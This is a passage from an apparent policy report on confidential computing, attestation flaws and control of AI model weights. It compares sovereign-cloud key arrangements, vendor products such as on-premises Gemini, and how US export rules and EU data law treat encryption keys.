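Attestation can fail even when no chip has been broken. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that secures ordinary web traffic. The team found that an attacker could silently redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one, because the protocol checks what software a server is running but does little to verify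 which server it is. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that such a diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack.

### The attackers that vendors leave out

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, sorts possible attackers into four groups: other customers on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. The last group includes anyone with great power to coerce suppliers. Hardware vendors promise some protection against other customers and administrators, but none against physical attackers or manufacturers.

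Those exclusions remove two of the four states in the example. State B can buy identical servers to practise on and then take the server out of the rack, and state D can pressure the chip maker.

Vendors sometimes fix flaws that they exclude from their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns a flaw that requires physical access and that AMD places outside its threat model, but AMD still released firmware against it in December 2025. A custodian cannot rely on such fixes, because the vendor has not promised them.

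ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is a useful layer of defence that makes some attacks harder, especially those by other customers, but is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone facing that threat to switch to a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a building they control. It adds that the technology cannot by itself meet section 19.6, on exposure to non-European law, of SecNumCloud, the agency's rulebook for trusted cloud services.

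Some of ANSSI's reasons concern gaps in certification and verification rather than broken chips. When it wrote, no evaluation standard under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying security products, covered this kind of remote execution. Customers renting confidential virtual machines from cloud companies could not verify every step of the start-up, because the cloud company supplied the first code to run and often did not let anyone inspect it. No hardware security module, the tamper-resistant device in which banks and cloud companies keep keys, could check such a machine's attestation itself. Engineers can fix all of these problems, and customers who run their own servers can already verify the full start-up with expert help.

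The problem of physical attacks has grown since ANSSI published the paper on 17 October 2025. Intel and AMD issued their notices on TEE.fail eleven days later.

### Updates and revocation

An update works well when the maker can replace the flawed code and the attestation report shows whether a machine has the replacement. In 2024 Google's security team found that AMD processors did not properly check the signatures on microcode. AMD issued new microcode and, where necessary, firmware that lets a protected virtual machine confirm from its attestation report that the fix is installed. A custodian can then raise the minimum version it accepts, and an operator that has not updated gets no key at the next renewal.

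Requiring patched firmware doesn't help when the flaw is in the silicon, as with TEE.fail, or when a forger can claim any version, as with BadFuse. The maker or the custodian can still revoke a particular chip's key by no longer accepting it, but someone first has to know that the key has leaked. University researchers usually warn the maker months before they publish their results, but an intelligence service that had extracted a key would keep it secret and continue using it.

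Revocation is also harder at scale. Revoking one chip disrupts almost no one, but revoking a whole generation over a shared flaw would cut off every customer that uses those chips, so a chip maker will hesitate to do it. The custodian of a single model can be stricter, since it only has to find enough machines of another kind, but neither it nor the chip maker can undo a leak that has already happened.

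### Guarded sites and proof of address

Physical attacks need physical access, so guards, locks and cameras work against them. Ordinary attestation cannot confirm where a machine is, but Chuang and colleagues report that, after their disclosure, operators began checking that machines are in secure cloud sites. A stricter version of this check accepts only listed processors in places known to be secure.

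Several schemes try to fill the gap by having an organisation vouch for individual chips. Sakurai, who designed TEE Anchor at the Japanese confidential-computing company Acompany, compares it with these schemes and so has an interest in the result.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD chips only, and apparently closed to other organisations |
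| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel chips only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, using a separate security component called a TPM | The TPM has weaknesses of its own and adds 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations with a joint register | Costly checks, such as witnesses on site, and a majority vote for each addition |
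| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs the machines | Depends on that organisation's own security |

In TEE Anchor, the organisation signs a certificate for a chip's unique identifier. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation report, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the certificate. This extra step took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. It blocks many stolen keys because the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip. A key taken from a server in someone's garage would be tied to that server's chip, which the organisation has not certified.

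These schemes therefore protect well against false machines but much less against the host. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and state B can reach any machine on its soil. It can order the operator to give it physical access and say nothing. The certificate stays valid, the chip's identifier still matches, and the custodian in C sees nothing unusual. The same happens when a machine leaves the building, unless the organisation admits it and revokes the certificate.

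Guarded sites and proof of address both make location matter again. A custodian that uses them has to consider whose police can enter the building, which holding the key abroad was supposed to make less important. C could reasonably release its key to a data centre in an ally's territory but refuse to release it to the same chip, running the same software, in a rival's. In that case, most of C's security comes from the ally. C still has to judge the host, and the key lets it act on that judgement.

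Proof of Cloud is the most interesting design for states that distrust each other, because no single member controls the register. If states ran such a register and sent the witnesses, it would amount to an inspection regime, and B would have to agree to let the inspectors in.

### Hardware that defends itself

A sealed enclosure is meant to protect the machine wherever it is. Sensors detect an attempt to open it, and the device erases its keys before anyone can read them. Hardware security modules already work this way. B could still destroy the machine or switch it off, but should gain nothing by opening it.

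*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, describes two difficulties in making AI hardware tamper-resistant. The main US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, was not written explicitly with nation-state attackers in mind, and the chips inside today's modules are simple compared with an AI accelerator. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. A tamper-resistant enclosure also does not protect against flaws like Mior, which an attacker can exploit without opening the case.

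Gekker and colleagues therefore propose a secure weight module, or SWM, which would combine the enclosure with a new kind of accelerator. The module would store the weights and do all the computing inside the sealed boundary. It would have no operating system, no hypervisor and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. Questions and answers would pass through a narrow interface that the hardware enforces. Today's TEEs depend on dozens of components, any of which might expose the weights if compromised. A much simpler device would give attackers fewer components to target, and engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it behave as intended.

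A working SWM would be the best technical case for control from a distance, because that control would not depend on the goodwill of the building's owner. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it could support international agreements on where models run and who has access to them. But nobody has built one, and they expect the complete module to take several more years. Their design covers only running a finished model, so it would give a custodian no control over training. The largest models would also need dozens of sealed modules with protected links between them.

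The module would also need a root of trust, so someone would have to create and hold its keys. In today's TEEs, the chip maker does this by default. Gekker and colleagues think an SWM may need a different arrangement and want the question settled early. A state that accepted a sealed foreign box on its territory would rely on whoever made it and loaded its first keys, and could not open the box to check.

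## Who holds which keys in a sovereign cloud

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service that uses technical, organisational or legal means to limit foreign access or influence. Many governments already buy them, and suppliers often advertise that the customer keeps the keys. Those keys nearly always protect the customer's data, while separate keys, which the customer seldom holds, protect the model.

### Customer keys and weight keys

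Suppose a health ministry in state B runs a closed model from a developer in state A. The server is in B's capital, and the ministry has insisted on holding every key it can get.

| Key | What it unlocks | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage key | Patient records on the server's disks | Ministry in B |
| Backup key | Copies of the records in a second data centre | Ministry in B |
| Log key | Saved questions and answers | Ministry in B |
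| Weight key | The encrypted model | Developer in A |
| Key to the customised model | A version retrained on the ministry's records | Developer in A |

State B holds all the customer keys, which let it keep the developer from reading its stored records. Because it holds none of the weight keys, it cannot start the model if the developer refuses to release the weights. The developer can also stop the model.

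The customised model is the awkward case because the ministry's data helped shape its weights. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* give the customer sole use of a Google model that it has retrained, but Google owns the intellectual property and the customer must delete the model when the contract ends. A ministry that spent a year on retraining would then lose the retrained model, though it would keep its own records. Google claims less over an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a customer trains to work alongside the original model, but an adapter is of little use without that model.

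An open-weight model avoids this problem because it has no weight key. The ministry then depends on a foreign company for the chips but not for permission to use the model.

### Three tiers of sovereign cloud

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts the American cloud companies' products into three tiers. In tier 1, the American company owns and runs the cloud and adds technical controls. In tier 2, a local organisation runs a cloud built on American technology. Tier 3 consists of systems disconnected from the company's global cloud and sometimes from the internet. The survey comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which discloses funding from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but its conclusions are not especially favourable to these companies.

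| Design | Owner | Operator | Source of updates | Who can shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, while the customer can lock its own stored data |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS, through German subsidiaries | AWS staff living in the EU | AWS | AWS |
| S3NS (France) | Thales, as majority owner | S3NS | Google, through S3NS | S3NS at once, Google slowly by withholding updates |
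| Bleu (France) | Orange and Capgemini | Bleu | Microsoft, through Bleu | Bleu at once, Microsoft slowly |
| Delos (Germany) | SAP | Delos | Microsoft, through Delos | Delos at once, Microsoft slowly |
| Disconnected system | Customer or supplier | Customer, partner or supplier | Supplier, often on a portable drive | Whoever operates it |

The host state could also cut the power to any of these clouds on its territory.

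### Keys outside the provider's cloud

In tier 1, the customer's main protection is external key management. Files have the same two layers of keys as encrypted weights, but the customer keeps the second key in its own hardware security module. Each time the cloud service reads a file, it must send the encrypted data key to that module for decryption, and the customer can unplug the module at any time.

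Microsoft began a public preview of this service in July 2026, for data at rest only. By default, its customers' most sensitive keys stay in a dedicated device in Microsoft's data centre, and the company says its staff cannot read them. Microsoft recommends the external option only where a law or contract requires it, because a fault in the customer's device can make the customer's cloud data inaccessible.

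AWS's *External key stores* similarly warns that, for most customers, the added risk of delays and outages will outweigh the perceived security benefit. AWS recommends a round trip of 35 milliseconds or less between its data centre and the customer's device. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the device could in theory be 3,500 kilometres away, farther than Lisbon is from Warsaw. A customer can therefore keep the key in another country without much trouble.

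AWS also encrypts everything twice, once with its own key and once with the customer's, so neither can decrypt the data alone. If the customer permanently withdraws its key, AWS can no longer read the stored data, except where some services briefly keep the data's keys in memory. The customer cannot read the encrypted files outside AWS either, even with its own key, so a government that expects a dispute with AWS should first make a separate copy of its data.

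Google Cloud's *Introduction to Key Access Justifications* describes a service that attaches a reason to each request for a customer's external key. The customer can approve or deny the request based on that reason, and so has a say in whether stored data is decrypted for use. However, Google's systems supply the reason, so the customer still has to trust Google to state it honestly.

AWS signs its requests so that the customer's device can verify who sent them, but the signature does not show what AWS's software will do with the decrypted data. To control that as well, the customer would need attested key release, which means combining its external key with confidential computing and releasing the key only to software it has approved.

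The American company also remains subject to American law, including orders to disclose data. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe and to compensate customers if they disclose data in breach of EU privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an implicit admission that technical controls do not remove the companies' exposure to the United States. That seems right, because customers would not need a promise to contest such orders if the orders could never be issued.

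### Clouds run by a local company

Tier 2 changes who can receive such an order. At S3NS, Bleu and Delos, a European company employs the administrators and controls access to the servers. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as a jurisdictional "shield" against foreign demands for data. It should be stronger than a promise from Microsoft, since the American supplier may have no way to reach the data. Its strength depends on what access the supplier has in practice through remote support or the updates it writes.

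The AWS European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two tiers. AWS has separated it physically and logically from its global network and staffs it with EU residents, but AWS still owns all of it. Meinhardt and colleagues count it in tier 2 for mapping purposes but note that it offers narrower legal protection than a partner-owned cloud.

If Google or Microsoft abandoned its European partner, the servers would keep running at first, because the partner operates them. But the partner would receive no more security fixes and might struggle to maintain millions of lines of someone else's code, so the cloud would become less safe over months. A government could use that time to move elsewhere, which makes the arrangement worth paying for even if the cloud could not survive indefinitely.

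Running a cloud locally does not automatically give the operator the supplier's models. S3NS can control every server and every customer key in its data centres, but Google decides separately whether to place Gemini's weights there and on what terms. Under OpenAI's national partnerships, of which Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 in June 2026, partner countries can host OpenAI's models locally and adapt them to their languages, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Local hosting also depends on the supplier's plans. OpenAI, for example, made its own decision to shelve its British data-centre project.

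Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the large American companies' products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on them. The two sets of keys help explain this. Customer keys limit what a foreign company can learn about a government, but they don't ensure that the company's model stays available. Local rivals have a similar problem because most of the smaller companies in the survey build on foreign chips, clouds or models.

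### Cutting the connection

A tier 3 system has no remote off switch if it is fully disconnected. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the product needs no link to Google, and customers bring in new software on a portable drive. Microsoft sells a Sovereign Private Cloud that can run disconnected, and AWS has built separate regions for secret work.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main buyers, so much about these systems is classified. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected some of them are, and concerns that European defence agencies remain exposed to an American "kill switch" through their wider reliance on Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An isolated system still needs spare parts and security fixes, which the supplier can refuse to provide.

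### Gemini on a customer's own site

Google has gone further than most developers in placing closed weights on customers' premises. Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* announced the plan in April 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by late August the air-gapped version was generally available and a connected version was in preview. The two versions give Google very different powers.

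For the connected version, the customer buys a server that exactly matches Google's specification, a Dell machine with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The customer gives Google the machine's identification numbers, and a Google technician visits to install the software. After that, Google manages the software and the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The customer's prompts and documents stay on its own network.

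The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, and Dell states that the model and the data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory. The server must also keep exchanging attestation messages with Google over the internet, a process Google Cloud calls a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes.

This commercial product uses a short-term permission of the kind the Weight Custody Manifest describes. Google presents the heartbeat as a security check, but it could also stop the model by declining to answer. The customer must also subscribe to an Intel certificate service before ordering the product, which gives Intel's home country leverage over its use.

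In April 2026, Cirrascale, an American cloud company, began offering Gemini on the same kind of server. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the weights exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He also said that tampering makes the machine shut down and record a violation, after which it has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

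Google's public documentation does not confirm the claim about memory. It lists six large drives in the server for the confidential virtual machines' data. The claim and the documentation are consistent if the drives hold only an encrypted copy of the model, or no copy, and readable weights exist only in memory. In either case, a restart requires a key or the whole model from outside the TEE.

Driggers also described the appliance as fully disconnected from Google's cloud, whereas the connected version in Google's documentation requires a constant internet connection. Cirrascale advertises both connected and air-gapped deployments, so he may have meant a different configuration. He said that for customers that can never connect, Cirrascale will take away the old server, purge it and deliver another with the new model version.

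*VentureBeat* also reported that even someone who physically possesses the hardware cannot get at the weights. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because the server in Google's specification has DDR5 memory and relies on Intel's SGX attestation, the combination that Chuang and colleagues broke in *TEE.fail*. Nobody has publicly reported extracting Gemini this way, and Google may have added undisclosed defences.

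Google's contract for the air-gapped version suggests that the company does not rely on hardware alone. The customer must keep the machines in secured rooms, escort visitors, track who has had custody of the equipment and let only a reasonable number of people near the models. Google may immediately suspend the customer's use of the models if the customer breaches these duties.

The contract also limits who may operate the system. A customer or partner can run the air-gapped cloud itself if it installs each new release within 30 days of notice. But Google supplies the generative models on its main AI platform, including Gemini, only where Google is the operator. A customer that wants those models must therefore let Google run the cloud, even though it is disconnected from Google's network. The customer gets no licence to the models and may not download any part of them.

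| Who withdraws | Connected server | Air-gapped system |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The model stops after about 30 minutes. The customer keeps its data and its server, on which it could run an open-weight model. | Google cannot stop the model over a network. It can recall its operators, end updates and terminate the contract. |
| Customer | It cuts the power or the connection. Google loses a sale but keeps its model. | It ends the contract and must delete Google's models. Google has to verify this on site or take the customer's word. |
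| Host state, by seizing the machine | It gets readable weights only if it can break the hardware's protection, and the model soon stops. | It still cannot read the weights without breaking that protection, but it may be able to keep the model running. |

The connected version gives Google a reliable veto, so relying on it is risky for any government work that could not stop for half an hour. In a dispute, the air-gapped version is safer for the customer but riskier for the developer, because a host state that ignored the contract might keep using the model without reading its weights. A developer could reduce that risk by making permission expire on a fixed date, but this would bring back the dependence that the customer chose the air-gapped version to avoid.

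### Germany's data trustee

In November 2015 Microsoft announced Microsoft Cloud Germany, which would run its Azure cloud and other services from data centres in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. T-Systems, a German subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, served as data trustee and controlled access to customer data, including Microsoft's access.

Microsoft's engineers could not access those data without approval from T-Systems or the customer. Once access for a repair was approved, T-Systems opened it for a limited time and supervised the work. T-Systems, as trustee, operated under German law, so an American order to Microsoft would have reached a company that could not access the data on its own.

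The service opened in September 2016. In August 2018, Microsoft announced German data centres connected to its global cloud and stopped taking new customers for the trustee version. It closed Microsoft Cloud Germany on 29 October 2021. Customers had paid more for a service with fewer features, because engineers had to deliver and maintain everything separately from the global cloud. Microsoft said that customers' needs had changed and that isolation limited the flexibility and consistency they wanted.

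The closure shows that too few customers would pay for isolation at the time. It is little evidence of whether the legal design worked, because no public court case tested it. Demand has since grown. Bleu and Delos also go further than the German trustee did, because in each the local company runs the whole cloud instead of supervising Microsoft's access to it.

A trustee could in principle hold weight keys too. A company in state B would keep the key to a foreign model and, under an agreement with the developer, release it to approved machines even if the developer later changed its mind. But the developer would have to give up far more than Microsoft did under the German arrangement. T-Systems guarded data that belonged to Microsoft's customers, whereas a weight trustee could keep the developer's most valuable asset running against its wishes. No product in the Stanford survey gives a government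 that power over a closed American model.

### What SecNumCloud requires

France's SecNumCloud is the strictest well-known national standard of this kind. Its current version, 3.2, dates from 2022, and section 19.6 sets out the protection against non-European law:

- **Seat.** The provider must have its registered office, central administration or main establishment in an EU member state.
- **Ownership.** A company based outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent of the provider's capital or voting rights, and all such companies together no more than 39 per cent.
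- **Access.** A non-European supplier must have no practical means of obtaining the data that the service handles.
- **Autonomy.** The provider must be able to keep operating the service on its own.

Other sections of SecNumCloud require the provider to store and process customers' data in the EU and to protect the encryption keys with suitable software or hardware. They do not require the customer to hold those keys. A French provider with French administrators can hold them and still qualify, because SecNumCloud relies mainly on who the provider is. External key management is instead designed for cases where the provider may be under foreign control.

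S3NS announced in December 2025 that its main service, which runs on Google's technology, had qualified under SecNumCloud. The standard thus permits American software as long as the American company cannot access the data or control the provider. SecNumCloud does not entitle S3NS to Google's weights. To offer Gemini inside the qualified service, Google would have to protect the weights from S3NS while S3NS protected customers' data from Google. Attested hardware could help with both, though ANSSI has concluded that confidential computing cannot satisfy section 19.6 by itself.

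### The European Union's criteria

The European Commission published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for a €180 million purchase of cloud services for EU institutions. The framework grades services on eight objectives, whereas SecNumCloud gives a provider a pass or a fail. For each objective, a service gets a level from 0, where non-EU parties have exclusive control, to 4, where the technology and operations are fully under EU control. The buyer can set a minimum level for each objective and then compare the bids that meet every minimum by a weighted score.

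| Objective | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic (ownership and control of the provider) | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

The Commission covers customer keys under data and AI, where it asks whether the customer alone, and not the provider, has effective control over cryptographic access to the customer's data. Under law and jurisdiction, it considers exposure to foreign laws with cross-border reach and any channel through which a foreign authority could compel access.

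The data and AI objective also covers how far Europeans develop, train, host and govern the AI models. This comes closer to addressing who holds the keys to model weights than anything in SecNumCloud, but it is one factor in an objective worth a tenth of the score. A service could score nothing on supply chain and technology, get full marks on everything else, and still reach 65 per cent. The minimum levels therefore matter more than the total, and a buyer worried about losing access to a model would do well to ask for a separate commitment on its weights.

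The framework is a purchasing tool and does not bind private companies or national governments. Attempts to write similar requirements into EU-wide rules have moved slowly. Early drafts of a European cloud security certificate included French-style protection from foreign law, but a 2024 draft dropped it after member states disagreed. The certificate had still not been adopted when the Commission proposed revising the underlying Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. In April 2025, the Commission had also announced a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand European data-centre capacity and set common rules for public cloud purchases. Neither measure is yet in force.

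The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. It requires cloud providers to take steps against foreign government access to non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European or national law. It also gives customers a right to move their data to another provider, and from 12 January 2027 providers may no longer charge for the switch. That right doesn't cover the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, so a ministry leaving an American cloud can take its records, prompts and the model's answers, but the provider can keep the weights.

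## Laws that already turn on who holds the key

Key custody arrangements in sovereign clouds come mostly from contracts and purchasing standards. In three bodies of law, though, the legal position of an encrypted file or digital record can depend on who can decrypt or use it. US export rules treat some encrypted files sent abroad as if they had never left the country. European data protection law permits some foreign storage of personal data if the key stays in Europe. The law of digital assets treats control of a private key much like possession of a coin. The reasoning behind these laws may also apply to encrypted model weights, though nobody wrote them for that purpose.

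### Encrypted files that are not exports

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most civilian goods, software and technology. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in its April 2026 text, applies the rules to everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. Sending one of these items out of the country is ordinarily an export and may require a licence, though many items need none.

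Section 734.18(a)(5), known as the encryption carve-out, makes an exception for technology and software. Sending a file abroad or storing it there is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- The file is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it. It must stay unreadable between the sender's security boundary and the recipient's, and no third party may receive the means of decrypting it.
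- The encryption complies with the US standard FIPS 140-2 or works at least as well.
- Nobody intentionally stores the file in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China and Russia.

A security boundary can be a company's whole internal network, so its staff may decrypt files inside the network to scan them for viruses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that created the carve-out, explains that each boundary must lie within a single country. Otherwise a multinational company could draw one boundary around all its offices and move readable files between them.

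The carve-out follows from how the EAR define a "release" of technology. A release happens when a foreign person actually learns something from seeing an item or discussing it, and theoretical access is not enough. Storing an encrypted file with a foreign company that has no key is therefore not a release.

The regulations therefore control the key as well. Under section 734.19(a), anyone who would need authorisation to transfer the technology needs comparable authorisation to transfer "access information", if they know the transfer would lead to an unauthorised release. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives decryption keys, network access codes and passwords as examples.

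The Bureau of Industry and Security had first proposed to define handing over a key as an export in its own right. Commenters objected that this might make keys controlled items separate from the data they unlock, causing trouble for companies that store and send keys separately. The bureau replied that it had never intended this and rewrote the provision.

Because of this change, American authority over an encrypted file extends to its key, but keeping the key in the United States does not by itself bring the file under the EAR. Suppose a foreign developer stores its encrypted model in state B and keeps the key in a safe in the United States. If the model has no other American connection, it is not subject to the EAR. Moving the encrypted file to the United States would bring it under the EAR. In questions and answers published with the 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed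 that wholly foreign technology stored encrypted on an American server is subject to the EAR while it is there, though it does not become US-origin technology.

### The stored copy in state B

Suppose that state A in the four-state example is the United States, and that sending this model to state B would require a licence. This requirement is hypothetical. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not enforce it and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

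Storing an encrypted copy in B does not count as exporting the weights if the developer keeps the only key and B is not in Country Group D:5. The operator in B can back up the file or move it between disks. The developer can also download it, because the carve-out allows the sender and the recipient to be the same person. However, the bureau treats an encrypted device as a commodity that may need its own licence, so a developer that ships a server containing the encrypted weights to B must still check the controls on the server's chips.

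If B is in Country Group D:5, the developer loses the carve-out even if the key never leaves America. The carve-out covers data passing through such a country over the internet, but not data stored there. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited foreign policy as the reason for this limit. So location still matters under the American rule that gives the most weight to encryption.

State C has a veto because its independent custodian holds the key, but this arrangement could make the developer ineligible for the carve-out. The carve-out fails if a third party receives the means of decryption, and the bureau described a third party as someone outside the security boundary. The custodian is a separate company in another country, so it is hard to treat it as inside the developer's boundary in A. Unless the custodian counts as the intended recipient, giving it the key probably turns the original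 transfer of the weights to B into an export.

The developer could instead keep the key on its own device in C, where C could still give orders to the developer's local staff. It is less clear how the carve-out treats a custodian whose hardware security module can use the key but never reveals it. The custodian cannot read the key or the weights, but it can decide whether someone else decrypts them.

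### The running copy in state B

Once the custodian releases the key and the TEE decrypts the weights, unencrypted weights exist in B, though perhaps no person can read them. It is unclear under the EAR whether the carve-out still applies.

The developer would argue that the TEE is its own security boundary. The TEE is in one country and runs only software that the developer has approved, and the operator outside it never sees the weights. The developer would then be both sender and recipient, and no release would have occurred. The bureau's guidance offers some support for this argument. An American company may send secured technology to its own American employee in Britain without exporting it. Transfers between parts of a cloud service in different countries can also qualify as non-exports if the company encrypts the data before it crosses a border.

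A regulator could reply that the TEE is part of someone else's computer and that the real recipient is the operator, which gets the use of the model. Part of the bureau's British example is also less helpful to the developer. If the employee is a British national, access to the technology is a release and needs the same authorisation as an export to Britain. Sending a file out of the United States is itself an export unless an exception applies, so a developer that loses the carve-out has exported the weights even if it can show that no foreigner saw them.

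The most useful guide is the bureau's explanation that no third party may have "the ability to access the data in clear text". Under that test, there is a good case that a TEE the operator cannot open qualifies, but a much weaker case for one vulnerable to attacks like *TEE.fail* or *Mior*. A developer could therefore meet the carve-out's conditions on one processor and fail them on another without changing its contract, software or key location. It would do better to get a licence than to rely on its chip maker's threat model.

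The flaws matter for the custodian too. Section 734.19(a) applies only if the custodian has "knowledge" that releasing the key will lead to an unauthorised release, but the EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that it will. A custodian that sends a key to a well-guarded machine in an allied country can plausibly say it expected no leak. That claim would be much harder to make if the key went to a chip with a published flaw, held by a government known to want the weights.

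If the operator breaks into the TEE, the operator is responsible for the release. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a hacked database, where the hacker, not the unwitting victim, causes the release. This helps the developer in an American court but does little to recover the weights from B.

### A clearer rule for military technology

The State Department regulates military items separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR carve-out, in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, closely follows the EAR version but is stricter about the recipient, who must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive the readable data.

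The ITAR also apply to the running copy. The State Department rule *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) defined "release" to include using a key to decrypt technical data that is outside the United States, even if an American does it and no foreigner sees the result. Decrypting ITAR-controlled weights in a TEE in B would therefore be a release, however secure the TEE is.

Commenters asked the department to add a knowledge test like the one in the EAR, and it refused. It also refused to protect companies that rely on a cloud provider's promise about where it stores their data. According to the rule in the Federal Register, an exemption lets most Americans working abroad open their employer's files, but a machine serving a model to foreign customers is very different from an engineer reading a document abroad.

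The ITAR would probably apply to few models, mainly those whose weights contain technical data about weapons. For those models, the two systems differ as follows.

| Situation | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stores an encrypted copy in B and keeps the only key | Not an export, if the conditions are met | Not an export, if the conditions are met |
| Developer stores the encrypted copy in an embargoed country | Carve-out unavailable | Carve-out unavailable |
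| Developer gives the key to an independent custodian in C | Carve-out probably lost | Carve-out probably lost |
| TEE decrypts the weights in B | Unclear, and may depend on the hardware | A release that needs authorisation |

### Keys that renew permission

In December 2024 the Commerce Department added section 734.19(b), which subjects software licence keys to the same controls as the software or hardware they unlock. These keys allow a customer to use a product or renew the right to use it. *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, a note from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, explains that a key for controlled hardware falls under the corresponding software category.

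The provision also applies if the original export needed no licence but the United States later requires one, for example by adding the customer to its Entity List of restricted parties. The supplier then needs a licence to provide any further key, even to renew a product the customer already has.

This could matter a great deal for a model whose permission to run must be renewed every 24 hours, as in the sample policy for Company N. If a renewal counts as a software licence key, the United States could add Company N to the Entity List and make the next day's renewal unlawful without an export licence. The model in B would then stop within a day, without American officials needing physical access to the server.

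An official could reasonably argue that the provision covers such a renewal, because the protected program that runs the model is software and needs the renewal to keep running. This is open to dispute, since a weight key decrypts a file, whereas an ordinary licence key permits someone to use a product. The provision also covers software and hardware, while the AI Diffusion Rule classed weights as technology.

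US authority here would come from the software's origin, so a custodian in C would need the same licence to send a key for US-origin software. The rule would still apply if the key service moved out of the United States, though it might be harder to enforce.

### Personal data with the key kept in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Keys became important after the *Schrems II* judgment of July 2020, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems about Facebook's data transfers to the United States.

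The Court struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement many companies used for such transfers. It found that American surveillance law allowed more access than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy in court. Companies could still use standard contract terms approved by the European Commission, but they had to check whether the destination's law undermined those terms. If it did, they had to add safeguards that raised protection to an essentially equivalent level, or stop the transfer.

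The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, listed the safeguards that the Court had not specified. The examples in its Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021, distinguish storing data from using it, much as engineers do.

Encryption can be enough for a foreign backup if the exporter encrypts the data before sending it and keeps sole control of the key. A trusted custodian in the European Economic Area, or in a place with equivalent protection, may also hold the key. The Board thus cares about the laws the custodian is subject to as well as its honesty, because a government that can compel the custodian can gain access to the data.

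The Board reached the opposite result for a foreign cloud company that needs readable data to do its work, where the authorities' powers go beyond what European law considers necessary. It could not think of any effective technical measure in that case. Encrypting the data in transit and on disk does not help if the cloud company has the keys. The Board did not rule out future technology that would let a company process data without access to them in readable form.

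Confidential computing may not be that technology. In its storage example, the Board required encryption to withstand the authorities of the destination country, given the resources they have. A TEE held to the same standard would have to resist physical attack by state B, which hardware vendors do not promise. For current TEEs, keeping the key in Europe therefore solves the storage case much better than the processing case.

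These examples have mattered less for transfers to the United States since July 2023, when the Commission approved a successor to Privacy Shield for American companies that join it. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to that approval in September 2025. The Board's reasoning remains useful for countries without a similar approval, and would matter again for the United States if its approval ended.

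### A French key for data on an American company's servers

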